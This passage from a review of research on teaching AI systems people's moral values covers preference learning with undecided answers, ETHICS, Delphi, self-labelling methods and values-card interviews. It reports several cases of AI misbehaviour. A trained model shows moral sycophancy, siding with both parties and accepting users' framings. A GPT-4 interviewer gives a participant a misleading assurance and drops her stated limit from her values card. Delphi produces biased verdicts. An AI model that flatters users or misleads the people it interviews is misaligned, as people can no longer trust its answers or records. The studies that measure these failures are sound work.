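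Across all 15 questions, the more popular patient received 83% of the forced votes. In the group with the coin, the figure was 89% ignoring the coin flips and 77% counting each flip as half a vote for each patient. The researchers found both differences statistically significant, but they seem to have treated one person's 15 answers as independent, which would overstate the certainty.

They also describe two patients who are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. People forced to choose between them overwhelmingly pick the lighter drinker, but most people flip a coin if they are allowed to. A learner trained on the forced choices would infer that nearly everyone thinks the fourth drink matters. Bigman and Gray found a similar problem with choices about self-driving cars when they added an option to treat people equally.

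McElfresh and colleagues wrote formulas for five possible reasons to flip a coin: the patients are too similar, they are too different, neither is good enough, both are very good, or neither is better on every feature. In a second survey, 106 people used the coin at least once in 40 comparisons. "Too similar" fit best for 29 people, "both very good" for 22, and a neural network with no built-in reason for 30. "Too different" fit best for 11. That is an odd reason to hesitate, and the researchers fitted each model to only 20 answers per person, which suggests that some of these results are noise.

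What Flanigan and Si call conflict combines "too similar" with "both very good", and what they call indifference resembles "neither is good enough". They add an explanation of the hesitation, which is that the person's priorities disagree. They did not fit their model to anyone's choices, but they searched the transcripts of the 20 kidney interviews conducted by Keswani and colleagues for signs of indecision. They found signs in at least one of the three choices for 18 people, and in at least two choices for eight. One interviewee said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." But the signs included phrases such as "probably" and "I guess", and Keswani and colleagues reported only six people as unsure of their judgments.

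### How much forced answers distort the result

Flanigan and Si estimated the damage by simulating 40 people with random weights on five priorities, one for each feature of a patient. All the priorities were separable, so Mina's problem could not arise. A learner asked forced questions until its estimates settled, assuming that the answers followed the Bradley-Terry model. The simulated people did follow that model except when they were undecided (with both thresholds at 0.25), in which case they used one of three methods.

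| What people do when undecided | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Follow the most important priority that separates the options | 1.1% | 17% |
| Choose the patient most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The average loss is how much the learned rule gives up, as a share of the typical gap between the best and worst candidates. The worst-case loss is the most it gives up on any single case, as a share of the largest possible gap. The learned weights were less accurate than the average losses suggest, with errors of 14–24% of the maximum possible. When people followed their most important priority, the learner gave that priority too much weight in 38 of 40 runs.

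So a rule can work well in typical cases even if its weights poorly describe what the person values. The averages come from randomly generated patients, and a hospital that faced more of the difficult cases would lose more. The losses also measure distance from the rule with the highest weighted total. Under internal pluralism, a person may not consider that rule best. Flanigan and Si say they use the total for convenience and do not claim it is what the person most prefers.

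They treat favouring patients like oneself as a distortion but include favouring one's own family among the priorities. People's choices alone could not justify treating the two differently. The distinction is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann described, and it determines what counts as an error.

### Letting people say "I cannot decide"

An undecided answer can be more informative than a choice. Suppose only two priorities matter, with weights w and 1 − w, and patient A's advantage on the first equals patient B's advantage on the second. Ignoring noise, a forced choice of A shows only that w is at least 0.5. If the person can also say that she is torn, and her threshold for a clear preference is 0.25, then choosing A shows that w is at least 0.625, choosing B shows that it is at most 0.375, and being torn shows that it is in between. Every answer then rules out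 more than half of the possible weights.

In the simulations with both thresholds at 0.4, a learner that used undecided answers needed about 25 questions to bring its total error in the weights below 0.05 on a scale that runs to 2. A learner that forced choices still had an error of 0.16 after 100 questions, even though its simulated people followed the Bradley-Terry model perfectly. Allowing people to say "I cannot decide" therefore cut the number of questions needed to get the error below 0.05 by at least three quarters. Discarding the undecided answers was worse than forcing a choice, with an error of 0.34 after 100 questions. Asking people to distinguish conflict from indifference barely changed the speed of learning. Forced choices did better only at the highest levels of indecision.

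These gains depend on people reporting their indecision accurately. Flanigan and Si acknowledge that real people might report indecision to avoid the effort of deciding, and that the gains may be smaller if the learner doesn't choose its questions carefully. Their simulation also gave the learner the correct model of how indecision arose in the simulated people, whereas McElfresh and colleagues found that no single reason explains everyone's indecision. If someone flips a coin because she doesn't want to play God, this learner would wrongly infer that her priorities are evenly balanced or barely relevant.

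More specific options might help. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), a study of language models, replaced the coin flip with statements such as "Both patients deserve the kidney" and "Both patients are too similar". A survey could offer people the same statements.

### Asking for the priorities first

Flanigan and Si propose priority-aware learning. The learner first asks the operator to describe how the rule should and should not behave, and turns each priority she mentions into a way of scoring rules. It then asks her to compare options and explain her answers. If an explanation reveals a new priority, the learner adds it to the list and reinterprets her earlier answers. Once the learner has the list, each answer narrows the range of possible weights, as in the example with w.

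This could help the person who wants a 55–45 split, because a learner that accounted for her target would not treat her answers as a general preference for northern patients. It would help Mina less. The learner would detect that she cares about an even split, but Flanigan and Si prove that questions about single cases cannot reveal how much she cares, and they accept that such priorities call for other kinds of question.

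Flanigan and Si have not tested the full procedure on people or in simulations. Their simulations cover only the easiest part, finding the weights when the learner already knows the priorities and all of them are separable. Turning words into scores may be harder. "Save as many people as possible" could mean that a rule scores better the more often it saves the larger group, or that it scores nothing unless it always does. A single exception would lower the score slightly on the first reading but reduce it to nothing on the second. They suggest the learner keep several readings open and ask the operator when the difference would affect a decision.

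They also expect people to mention their most important priorities most readily. That is plausible, but people may also mention priorities that hardly affect their choices, as the participants in the kidney study with the most stable answers seemed to do. The model would allow "favour my relatives" or "keep costs down" as readily as "treat people equally". If the operator listed her priorities in her own words, the learner could at least ask her which ones she considers moral.

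## Training language models on moral judgments: Delphi

Researchers can collect moral judgments that many people have already made about everyday life and train a language model to predict them, instead of asking each operator dozens of questions. The best-known attempt is Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI released in October 2021. A user types a short description of an action, such as "helping a friend spread fake news", and Delphi returns a verdict, in this case "it's bad".

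### ETHICS, an early test

A year earlier, *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, the first broad test of whether language models can predict common moral judgments. ETHICS contains more than 130,000 examples divided into five tasks. The table gives the scores of ALBERT-xxlarge, the model that did best on average after training on part of the data.

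| Task | What the model has to judge | Chance | Ordinary test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justice | Is this a reasonable ground for treating someone differently? | 6.3% | 59.9% | 38.2% |
| Deontology | Is "the dog was walked 30 minutes ago" a fair excuse for not walking it? | 6.3% | 64.1% | 37.2% |
| Virtue | Does "honest" describe someone who returned extra change? | 8.2% | 64.1% | 37.8% |
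| Utilitarianism | Which of two events is more pleasant? | 50% | 81.9% | 67.4% |
| Commonsense | Did the narrator do something clearly wrong? | 50% | 85.1% | 59.0% |

Random guessing scores low on the first three tasks because a model had to answer every question in a related group correctly to get credit. The hard test used a filter meant to remove examples that a model could solve from superficial cues.

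These scores are now out of date. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) got a model with 7 billion parameters, small by today's standards, to label a sample of the commonsense cases with 96% accuracy without showing it any human labels. That part of the test is probably too easy for leading models. Harder cases remain unresolved. *Consistency Is Not Validity* cites research from 2025 in which models disagreed with people, and with each other, about everyday dilemmas.

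ETHICS leaves such cases out on purpose. Paid online workers in the United States, Canada and Britain wrote most of the scenarios, other workers relabelled them, and the researchers discarded those with low agreement. The longer commonsense cases came from a Reddit forum where users vote on whether the poster was in the wrong, and the researchers kept only posts with at least 100 votes and 95% agreement. They also avoided topics such as mercy killing. These choices give the test clear answers, but they remove the cases in which a system would need to know its operator's own values. If 95% of voters condemn an act, a system can guess the operator's view without learning anything about her.

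Hendrycks and colleagues tested whether models' predictions were less certain when people disagreed, using about 1,000 Reddit posts on which voters had split. In pairs of one contentious and one clear-cut post, the predictions were less certain for the contentious post only 56–69% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

In the utilitarianism task, workers ranked events by how pleasant they would be for a typical American, not by whether they were right or wrong. Models learned to score events from these rankings using the Bradley-Terry formula. One model scored winning $100,000 at 15.2 and winning $101,101 at 11.5, which implies a 98% chance that people would find the smaller prize more pleasant. It also scored a half-full cup above a half-empty one. Hendrycks and colleagues reported these failures. They presented ETHICS as a way to measure moral knowledge and said the dataset was too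 small to teach it.

### The norm bank

Delphi's developers set out to teach it moral judgment. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) describes their training data, the Commonsense Norm Bank, as a "moral textbook" for machines. They assembled it from existing datasets, and it contains about 1.7 million judgments, according to the project's final account, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025).

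| Source | Contents | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | Rules of thumb about everyday situations | 1.5 million |
| Moral Stories | Short stories with a moral and an immoral action | 144,000 |
| Social Bias Frames | Online posts, with labels for offensiveness | 28,000 |
| ETHICS | Short commonsense scenarios | 21,000 |

The 1.7 million items came from a smaller number of human judgments, because the researchers used templates to produce several items from one judgment. For example, they turned the rule "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" into one statement for Delphi to accept and a negated one, "it is rude to protect the feelings of others", for it to reject. They also turned statements into questions and combined actions with different circumstances. This helps a model handle varied phrasing, but it adds no new moral opinions.

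Delphi learned two main tasks. In the yes/no task, which has 478,000 items, it accepts or rejects a moral claim such as "women cannot be scientists". In the free-form task, which has about 1.2 million items, it classifies an action as good, bad or a matter of personal discretion, then adds a few words such as "it's rude". An early version also compared pairs of actions. The researchers started from an 11-billion-parameter language model already trained in common sense, because many verdicts depend on facts. For example, judging whether a child may touch a socket with a coin requires knowing about electricity.

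### How well it predicted

The researchers tested Delphi on 1,000 examples it had not seen. Three crowdworkers, people paid to do short tasks online, judged each answer. The majority judged Delphi right 92.8% of the time.

| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-3, no examples in the prompt | 60.2% |
| GPT-3, with examples | 82.8% |
| GPT-3.5, no examples | 79.4% |
| GPT-4, no examples | 79.5% |
| Delphi | 92.8% |

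Jiang and colleagues conclude that general training does not fully equip a model to predict moral judgments. But their comparison favors Delphi, which had trained on items in the same format from the same sources, while GPT-4 had seen none. GPT-3 gained 22.6 points from a handful of examples, so unfamiliarity with the task probably explains much of its deficit. Delphi reached 86.9% on an automatic version of the test after training on only 0.1% of the examples, fewer than 2,000, so the underlying model seems to have had most of the necessary ability already.

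Delphi was good at adjusting to context. It labelled killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. The researchers wrote 259 situations of this kind, with added details of varying complexity. When a detail changed people's verdict, Delphi's verdict always moved in the same direction, and it moved by the right amount 74.5% of the time. This is an advance on a fixed list of features like GenEth's, because nobody had to specify in advance that saving a child matters.

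### Bias, wording and compound situations

Visitors to the website quickly got Delphi to produce racist and sexist verdicts, and even some that favoured genocide, according to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*. Within days the developers added a disclaimer, and soon afterwards terms that users had to accept. The article also reports that Delphi rated spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children as okay, and gave a negative verdict only at $15 billion.

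Small changes of wording could alter Delphi's verdict. Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?* gives an example in which "becoming a robot" was bad but "becoming a cyborg" was acceptable. Delphi also had trouble with compound situations in which one half was illegal or terrible and the other sounded harmless. The developers gave "performing genocide if it creates jobs" as an example of a mistake that people rarely make. In a passage quoted by Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas*, they acknowledged that being in a hurry should never excuse running a red light, and that Delphi struggled with such cases. That error matters for the driver who speeds past the school, because she has the same excuse.

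To measure bias, Jiang and colleagues combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 kinds of people, which made 8,094 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi gave the wrong answer to 1.3% of them. The error rate was highest, at about 6%, for groups defined by social or economic status, such as homeless people. When they changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the overall rate fell to 0.2%, so Delphi may have made some of the original errors by describing how the world is rather than how it ought to be. Other errors, including some about people from North Korea, occurred with both wordings.

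Delphi also had little knowledge of other cultures. It correctly classified greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek as normal in France and rude in Vietnam, but it classified eating with the left hand in India as normal, though many people there find it offensive.

### Objections to learning morality from a crowd

Better data could fix many of these errors, but Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* that the project would be unsafe however accurate the model became.

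Their first objection is to whose judgments Delphi learned. In the source datasets that describe their annotators, those annotators were overwhelmingly white and American, and much of the material came from the same Reddit forum that supplied ETHICS. They argue that even a perfect model would only reproduce a poll of that population at that time.

Many of the judgments are also not about morality. Delphi called drinking soy milk bad for someone with a soy allergy, which is medical advice, and said "you shouldn't" drink coffee if you're Mormon, which is a religious rule. An earlier response, *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), made the same point. The word "should" is also ambiguous. Whether you should do your homework may depend on what you want, what you are trying to achieve or what the rules require, and Talat and colleagues count only the last as an ethical question.

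Averaging people's moral judgments is another problem. When many people guess the weight of an ox, their average guess will be close to the true weight, which can be checked by weighing the ox. Talat and colleagues argue that there is no such way to check an average moral judgment. They give the example of prejudice against Roma people, which majorities hold in some parts of Europe. A model trained on those majorities' judgments would learn the prejudice as common sense. The averaged model of the Moral Machine voters had the same weakness in how it treated social status.

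Talat and colleagues also say that Delphi turns description into prescription. A survey might find that 80% of Americans think an act is wrong. Delphi outputs only "it's wrong", and a user who asks it what to do receives a moral instruction. Disagreement among annotators is useful in a survey but is a problem for a system that must give one answer. The objection applies most strongly to the format of the output. If the output were "most of the people we asked would call this wrong", it would describe those people's views, and the user could decide how to use it. But the objection would apply again if someone let the prediction control what a machine does.

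Finally, Delphi gives verdicts without reasons. Moral views change because people argue about them, as they did over slavery, and a two-word answer contains no reasoning to argue with. It is also unclear who is responsible for a verdict. The crowdworkers never saw the case that Delphi is judging, and they have no control over how it uses their opinions. Talat and colleagues would rather have people make the moral decisions and have engineers build in specific safety measures, as they do with seat belts. That works for known hazards, but an assistant that handles open-ended requests will have to respond to situations that nobody planned for.

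### The developers' replies

Jiang and colleagues accept much of this. They describe the annotators as mainly educated, white and American, release the norm bank without endorsing its contents, and write that Delphi "certainly is not ready to serve as an authoritative guide" to everyday decisions. They state its purpose as investigating how far AI systems can learn to predict people's moral judgments. Their earlier account made a stronger claim, that Delphi gives "the correct judgment" 92.8% of the time. The 2025 version reports that Delphi's predictions match the crowdworkers' labels 92.8% of the time, which is what they measured.

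Delphi's developers defend mixing moral judgments with other social judgments by citing work in moral psychology, including Stich's, which found no coherent line between moral rules and conventions. This reasonably justifies including rudeness, but it is a weaker justification for including the soy allergy, which is a question of self-interest rather than morality or convention. Because Delphi mixes these judgments, it also cannot help to separate an operator's moral values from her manners or her concern for her health.

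Delphi's developers defend learning from examples partly because it reduces the influence of their own values. They trace the idea to the philosopher John Rawls, who suggested in 1951 that studying many of people's moral judgments could reveal the principles behind them. Rawls later added that principles of justice should correct widespread prejudices, and the developers tried two ways of making such corrections.

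The first, Delphi+, used more data. The researchers took about 78,000 queries from the public website, many about gender, race or other identities, and asked at least three annotators to correct Delphi's answer to each. Training on the results cut the error rate on the human rights statements from 1.3% to 0.7%. The researchers decided which gaps to fill, so their values had more influence on Delphi+ than on the original.

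The second, a hybrid system, adds rules. It breaks an event such as "shooting a bear to save your child" into parts, writes paraphrases of it, and gets Delphi's verdict on each. It then applies ten rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill" and "do not cause pain". The verdicts often contradict one another, so the system looks for the set of judgments to keep that maximises:

total weight of the judgments kept + number of contradictions resolved

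A contradiction counts as resolved when the system drops at least one of the two judgments. Delphi's verdicts on the whole event and its paraphrases have a weight of 3, and all other judgments have a weight of 1. Suppose Delphi approves of an event, but four judgments about its parts and the rules contradict that approval. Keeping all five judgments scores 7, the sum of their weights. Dropping the four also scores 7, with 3 for Delphi's approval and 4 for the resolved contradictions. Dropping Delphi's approval scores 8, with 4 for the remaining judgments and 4 for the resolved contradictions. The system therefore drops the approval, and the majority of the remaining judgments decides the verdict.

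The hybrid did 3.7 points better than Delphi on difficult queries from the website and 2 points worse on the norm bank. Anyone can inspect which judgments led to a verdict, which partly answers the complaint about reasons. But these judgments show how the program reached its verdict, and may not make a good moral argument. The researchers also chose Gert's rules themselves. They say they do not endorse his theory and that others could substitute different rules, including ones that fit personal moral preferences. This could bring in an operator's values, though the operator would have to supply them.

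### Drawing out what models already know

Delphi's developers took GPT-3's poor score as evidence that AI systems need explicit moral teaching. Researchers now increasingly assume instead that a pretrained model, one trained only to predict text, may already be able to predict moral judgments, because its training text includes an enormous amount of moral argument, gossip and advice. If so, the task is to draw that ability out.

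Alizadeh and colleagues tested this with a method called Internal Coherence Maximization. The model receives a set of unlabelled claims, such as "it's polite to quit a job with no notice", and has to label each one true or false. The method searches for labels that score well on:

sum of log P(each label, given its claim and all the other labels) − penalty for contradictions

Here P is the probability that the pretrained model gives to a label. If the model has labelled "it's rude to leave a party without saying goodbye" as true, it will probably rate "false" as more likely for the claim about quitting a job. The penalty rules out combinations such as "A is better than B" and "B is better than A". The search starts with a few random labels, proposes changes one at a time, and keeps those that raise the score. It occasionally keeps one that doesn't, to avoid getting stuck. The researchers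 can then train the model on its own labels.

They tried this on four open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. On 2,024 yes/no items from the norm bank, each model's labels agreed with the human ones at least 81% of the time. The pretrained version of the smallest Llama model did little better than chance when asked directly. Chat versions of the models, which companies had already trained to be helpful and harmless, also did worse than the new labels. For three of the four models, training on the model's own labels worked slightly better than training on human labels.

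The gains on ETHICS varied by task. On justice and deontology, the smallest Llama model improved from about 58% to 80%. On utilitarianism, it improved only from 52% to 60%, and the largest model from 76% to 82%. The authors think that weighing outcomes is harder for models. But the task is to pick which event a typical American would find more pleasant, so the low scores may reflect difficulty guessing people's tastes more than poor moral reasoning.

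The method also reduced bias. On the human rights statements, the new labels were wrong 4.1% of the time, compared with 11.97% for the pretrained models and 9.85% for the chat models. The smallest improvements were for religion, sexual orientation and gender identity. The 8,094 statements consist of 38 sentences repeated with different groups of people, and the method favours labels that are easy to predict from one another, so it will tend to give the same answer for every group. That is correct on this test, but the improvement may not carry over to biases in less uniform text. Delphi's error rate on the same statements was 1.3%, although the prompts and models were different.

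In a larger experiment, the researchers used 4,000 of these labels to start training a reward model, which scores answers for a chatbot to learn from. It agreed with the human labels 71–75% of the time, close to the rate for a reward model trained on human labels. Their method could save people a lot of labelling, but it still depends on them, because success was measured by agreement with the norm bank's crowdworkers. Parts of these public datasets may also have been in the models' pretraining data.

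The main limit for operator value learning, which Alizadeh and colleagues acknowledge, is that the method seems to work only when the concept is already prominent in the model. One particular nurse's view of quitting without notice is not prominent in the way that common opinion about it is, so even fully coherent labels from the model will not reveal it.

### Consistent but no wiser

A model can also become more coherent without its judgment improving. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, Google DeepMind researchers hoped that a model rewarded for arguing well would also judge well. They used Gemma-4 4B, a small language model, and 156 dilemmas from classical works. For each dilemma, the model had to argue from one of five ethical frameworks, such as utilitarianism or care ethics. It wrote eight arguments, then compared every pair and picked the better argument in each. Arguments that won more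 comparisons earned a higher reward.

The model compared each pair of arguments in both orders, and the pair counted as a tie if the model's choice changed with the order. This kept an argument from winning merely because it came first. On arguments written by people, when the model made the same choice in both orders, that choice agreed with human ratings 78.5% of the time, so the model was a reasonable judge of argument quality.

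After training, the researchers tested the model on moral questions from other sources.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes its verdict when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Gives indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sides with whoever is telling the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the right moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

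The third row measures moral sycophancy. The model reads each party's account of a conflict in turn, and it fails if it agrees with both. The training left this almost unchanged but made the model much more decisive, so its answers used "must" and "should" more often and hedged less. The researchers suggest that a model rewarded for reaching a verdict learns to reach one from whatever premises the user supplies, because nothing in the training penalises it for accepting a false one.

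Sycophancy is a poor way to learn an operator's values, although it may look like loyalty. A system that tells both people in a quarrel that they are right has learned who is speaking, but not what either of them believes.

The model's new consistency didn't extend to judging arguments written by people. The order of presentation changed its verdict on 38.5% of pairs after training, compared with 29.9% before. Putting four carefully chosen examples in the prompt, which takes less compute than training, cut order effects to 2.1% and moral sycophancy to 26.8%, but the model then accepted the user's framing in 29% of posts. The study covers one small model and a single run of each version of the training, so larger models may behave differently. Whatever the size of the effect, consistency doesn't show that a model's moral judgments are right, since a model that called every action wrong would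 be perfectly consistent.

This is relevant to the method of Alizadeh and colleagues, which also rewards a kind of consistency. They could show that their coherent labels also matched common opinions because they had human labels to compare them with. Showing that a system had learned an operator's values would require the operator's own judgments.

### From the crowd to the operator

Suppose that 80% of people think it is wrong to read a partner's messages without asking, and 20% think it is fine between people who trust each other. A model that always predicts "wrong" will score 100% on a benchmark that uses the majority's answer, but it will always mispredict the view of one operator in five. More data from the same population would make the model more confident in the majority view without improving its predictions for those operators.

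Delphi has no input for who is asking. The driver who thinks that speeding past a school is wrong and the neighbour who thinks it is fine would get the same answer. Users can describe themselves in the query, but Delphi then predicts what its mostly white American annotators would say about people who fit that description. For example, it answers that a Mormon shouldn't drink coffee. A Mormon operator might agree, or might have thought about the rule and rejected it.

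Crowd judgments could still be a sensible starting point, as they were in Kim and colleagues' model of Moral Machine users. A language model could make first guesses about the operator's judgments in a far wider range of situations, as long as the system then used the operator's own answers to correct them.

Even an accurate prediction of an operator's judgment does not determine what a system will do. Other researchers used Delphi to steer characters in a text-based game away from harmful actions, and Jiang and colleagues used it to choose the most morally positive sentences for a story generator. In both cases, people had to connect Delphi's verdicts to the system's actions and decide how strongly the verdicts should influence them. Someone would likewise have to decide whether the driver's assistant should respond to the verdict "speeding there is wrong" by refusing to plan a fast route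 or by keeping quiet unless she asks.

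## Asking people to state their values

Delphi learned which actions a crowd would condemn, but not the crowd's reasons. A system could instead ask people what matters to them and let them answer in their own words. One reason to do so is that, as Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, people construct their preferences from their values and other reasons, so a system that learns only the preferences is unlikely to predict what someone would endorse in a new situation. This criticism applies widely, since most of the alignment papers that Smart and colleagues reviewed used preferences as a stand-in for values.

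Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call "preference" a thin concept because it means only that one option ranks above another. The ranking could mean that someone tends to choose the first option, that she likes it more, or that she judges it better all things considered. The driver tends to speed past the school, but she may not judge speeding better. Honesty, helpfulness and health are thick concepts, which both describe and evaluate. If you call a colleague honest, you express approval of her and also tell people something about how she behaves.

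A designer might accept this and treat each value as a feature with a weight, as several of the systems above do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this oversimplifies what values are. To judge whether an action was helpful, you must work out what the other person was trying to do and whether the action brought them closer to doing it. Using a weighted sum also means assuming that people can always trade one value against another. In their example, someone must choose between staying in a democracy, where she risks severe poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may be unable to say which is better.

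Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling decisions in three stages. The person first evaluates the options separately by each of her values, so the democracy does well on freedom and badly on security. She then tries to weigh these results against one another in this particular context, and may leave some options unranked. Finally, she decides what to do. A system could in principle infer the first two stages from her choices, but they doubt that choices contain enough information about what her values mean to her. Language models have learned a good deal about how people use words such as "honest", and could supply some of the missing information. This is a research agenda and not yet a working method.

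### From an answer to a values card

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, turned a similar view into a procedure. A chatbot interviews people and writes a "values card" for each person. People then judge which values are wiser than others in a given context, and their judgments link the cards into a "moral graph". Developers could train a model to follow the values ranked wisest. Klingefjord and colleagues tested every step except the training with 500 Americans who matched the population by age, sex and political affiliation.

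They follow the philosopher Charles Taylor in defining values as criteria that people use in making choices and that are not merely instrumental. Suppose you are choosing a restaurant for dinner with an old friend, and you want one that is open and where the two of you can talk intimately. Being open is only a practical requirement, but intimacy is part of what you care about in the friendship, so only intimacy counts as a value.

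Each card has a title, a sentence of instruction and a short list of things to pay attention to when choosing. Under the card "Igniting Curiosity", for example, ChatGPT should look for moments when the user's eyes light up, signs of genuine curiosity and chances to guide the user towards their passions. The list matters more than the title, because people use the same word for different values. Klingefjord and colleagues give three cards that could all be called honesty. One is about matching claims to the strength of the evidence, another about noticing how words could mislead, and the third about speaking in a way that feels true to oneself.

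*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed short written answers from 1,500 people in 75 countries about how an AI system should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and most other values came up in fewer than a quarter of answers. But people meant different things by truthfulness. Some wanted the system to cite sources, some wanted it to rely on experts, and some wanted it to include unpopular views. The answers averaged 40 words, so they probably reflect what first came to mind. The percentages are rough, because two people coding the same answers agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.49).

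Few people describe their values as lists of things they attend to, so the interviewer has to help them. In the moral graph study, each participant picked one of three questions that a user might ask ChatGPT. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what to do. In the others, a parent asks how to get a ten-year-old to do his homework, and someone asks what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 used. The participant said what ChatGPT should consider in its answer. The interviewer, GPT-4 with special instructions, then asked what they attend to when they make similar choices themselves. If they answered with a rule or a slogan, it could ask what good thing the rule protects, when they had lived by the value, or whom they admire for it. It then drafted a card describing the value, which the participant could ask it to change. Klingefjord and colleagues report that 97% of participants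 ended up with a card.

### An interview about abortion

Klingefjord and colleagues publish one interview in full, with a participant who chose the abortion question. She first said that the girl should do what Jesus would want, and that an abortion would be murder. When the interviewer asked for a personal story, she said that she had once thought she was pregnant in college, and would have had an abortion because she was more concerned about herself. Since then her faith had matured and she had changed her mind. The interviewer asked what she pays attention to now, and she mentioned other people's feelings, the full outcome of her actions and the guidance of the Bible.

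The interviewer wrote a card, "Religious Adherence", instructing ChatGPT to help users adhere to their religious beliefs. The participant agreed only if the user was a Christian, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow their faith would violate her own. The interviewer replied that the card was specific to her and would not guide conversations with all users, but she still said no. It then asked only about her own conversations with ChatGPT, and she answered, "Yes but only with fellow Christians." The interviewer thanked her for submitting her value, and the transcript shows no change to the card.

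The interviewer's assurance was misleading. The interviewer had opened by asking how ChatGPT should answer questions like the girl's, and the study's purpose was to combine everyone's values into one target for a model. The participant had stated a limit on her value three times, but the card left it out.

The card also leaves out her belief that abortion is murder. Klingefjord and colleagues consider this an advantage, because they think slogans and political positions hide values that people disagree about less. Leaving the belief out may help a group reach agreement, but it is a loss for a system meant to learn what she believes. The card records that she wants to follow her religion but not what she thinks it forbids, so an assistant with only the card would have to guess.

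Taylor's definition does not separate moral values from other values either. It excludes practical requirements such as opening hours but includes an intimate dinner and a child's curiosity, which most people would not consider matters of right and wrong. A card can therefore contain values that aren't moral and omit a moral rule the person holds firmly.

### Which value is wiser

A collection of cards does not determine what a model should do when two of them conflict. Klingefjord and colleagues asked people which of two values is wiser. They did not ask people to vote for the best card because they thought a vote would favour average values and ignore what people learn as they gain experience. By their definition, a person considers value A wiser than value B in a context if, once she has learned to choose by A, she no longer needs B there. This could be because A clarifies what was important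 about B all along, or because A balances B with something else that matters.

In the homework scenario, some participants wanted ChatGPT to instil discipline and others wanted it to ignite curiosity. GPT-4 proposed that both values were about achievement and personal growth, and wrote a story in which the narrator moves from discipline to curiosity. Forcing himself to stick to routines had exhausted him. Then a chat with a friend about astronomy led him to read about it effortlessly for hours, and he realised that curiosity was the better route to growth. Participants read the story and said whether the narrator had become wiser, answering yes, no or not sure. A link from discipline to curiosity goes into the graph if most of them say yes.

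Some pairs of values are not linked in the graph. For example, participants did not consider it wiser to move from igniting curiosity to fostering a healthy family environment, or the reverse. Klingefjord and colleagues describe such a move as a shift of focus to a different good. About 4% of the time, they found a conflict that no balancing value could resolve, and they left it out of the graph.

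To find the leading values, they used PageRank, the method that Google's founders devised for ranking web pages. In its usual form, every value starts with the same small score and passes 85% of its total to the values that people judged wiser, in equal shares:

score of a value = 1 + 0.85 × (shares received from less wise values)

Suppose participants judge discipline wiser than both strict limits and paying for good marks, and curiosity wiser than discipline. Strict limits and payment each score 1. Discipline scores 1 + 0.85 × 2 = 2.7, and curiosity scores 1 + 0.85 × 2.7 = 3.3. Curiosity comes first even though only one link leads to it and two lead to discipline. The scoring assumes that people who would move from payment to discipline, and from discipline to curiosity, would also endorse the move from payment to curiosity. Klingefjord and colleagues say this assumption needs more research.

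The stories are the weakest part of the procedure. GPT-4 chose which values to compare and wrote each story to make the change look like a gain in wisdom. One could as easily write the opposite story, about someone who drifted from hobby to hobby until he learned the discipline to finish something. Showing participants stories in both directions would reveal how much of the result comes from the writing. Klingefjord and colleagues found only one small cycle in the graph, in which A is wiser than B, B than C, and C than A, and they take the scarcity of cycles as a sign that people's judgments are coherent. It may partly reflect how consistently GPT-4 ranks some values as wiser than others. The researchers acknowledge that the model could bias the results and hope to replace its stories with real ones from participants' interviews.

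### What participants thought of the graph

The finished graph had 85 values and 100 links, and participants took about 15 minutes each. The system merged cards that seemed to express the same value, and 95% of participants felt that the merged card represented them well. Overall, 89.1% felt well represented by the process, 70.3% said they learned something about other people's values, and 75.2% gained respect for the other participants. People whose first answers sounded like slogans were no less likely than others to feel that their values expressed what they cared about.

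Klingefjord and colleagues also showed participants their own value in the graph beside one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise. They report that 89% thought their value had ended up in a fair position. In an appendix, they give 89% as the share of people with a "less wise" value who endorsed the winning value over their own. These are different claims, since the participant in the abortion interview might accept that her card was treated fairly and still reject the value at the top of its branch, which stresses a person's own relationship with her faith and her conscience.

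They hoped the graph would bring out relevant experience without anyone choosing the experts. To test this, they found 60 interviews in which participants said they had had or considered an abortion. The most common value in these interviews was "Informed Autonomy", which appeared in 22% of them, or about 13. As more participants took part, this value rose in the PageRank order, while its rank by direct votes fell slightly. This shows only that one value rose in one scenario. The graph cannot settle the moral questions of whether women with this experience are the right experts and whether their most common value is their wisest.

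Another test was whether values from one scenario carry over to another. Participants were about as likely to select cards from other scenarios (38.3%) as cards from their own (38.2%). But the system had first picked out the cards closest in theme to each participant's own value, which would have removed many that did not fit.

Klingefjord and colleagues did not show in this study that the graph makes a model behave better. They describe how training could work, but did not train a model this way: a system would identify the moral context at each point in a conversation, look up the leading value for it, and reward answers that follow that value's list. In their one sample conversation, about a child who refuses to take his Ritalin, they prompted GPT-4 to find suitable cards and follow them. The cards give more specific guidance than a principle such as being "supportive", but one of the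 researchers played the user, so the conversation is only an illustration.

An assistant for one operator would not need most of the graph. It could get the operator's card, with her own conditions attached, from the interview, and use the graph to suggest values she had not thought of. If it replaced her value with one that other people consider wiser, it would no longer be following hers.

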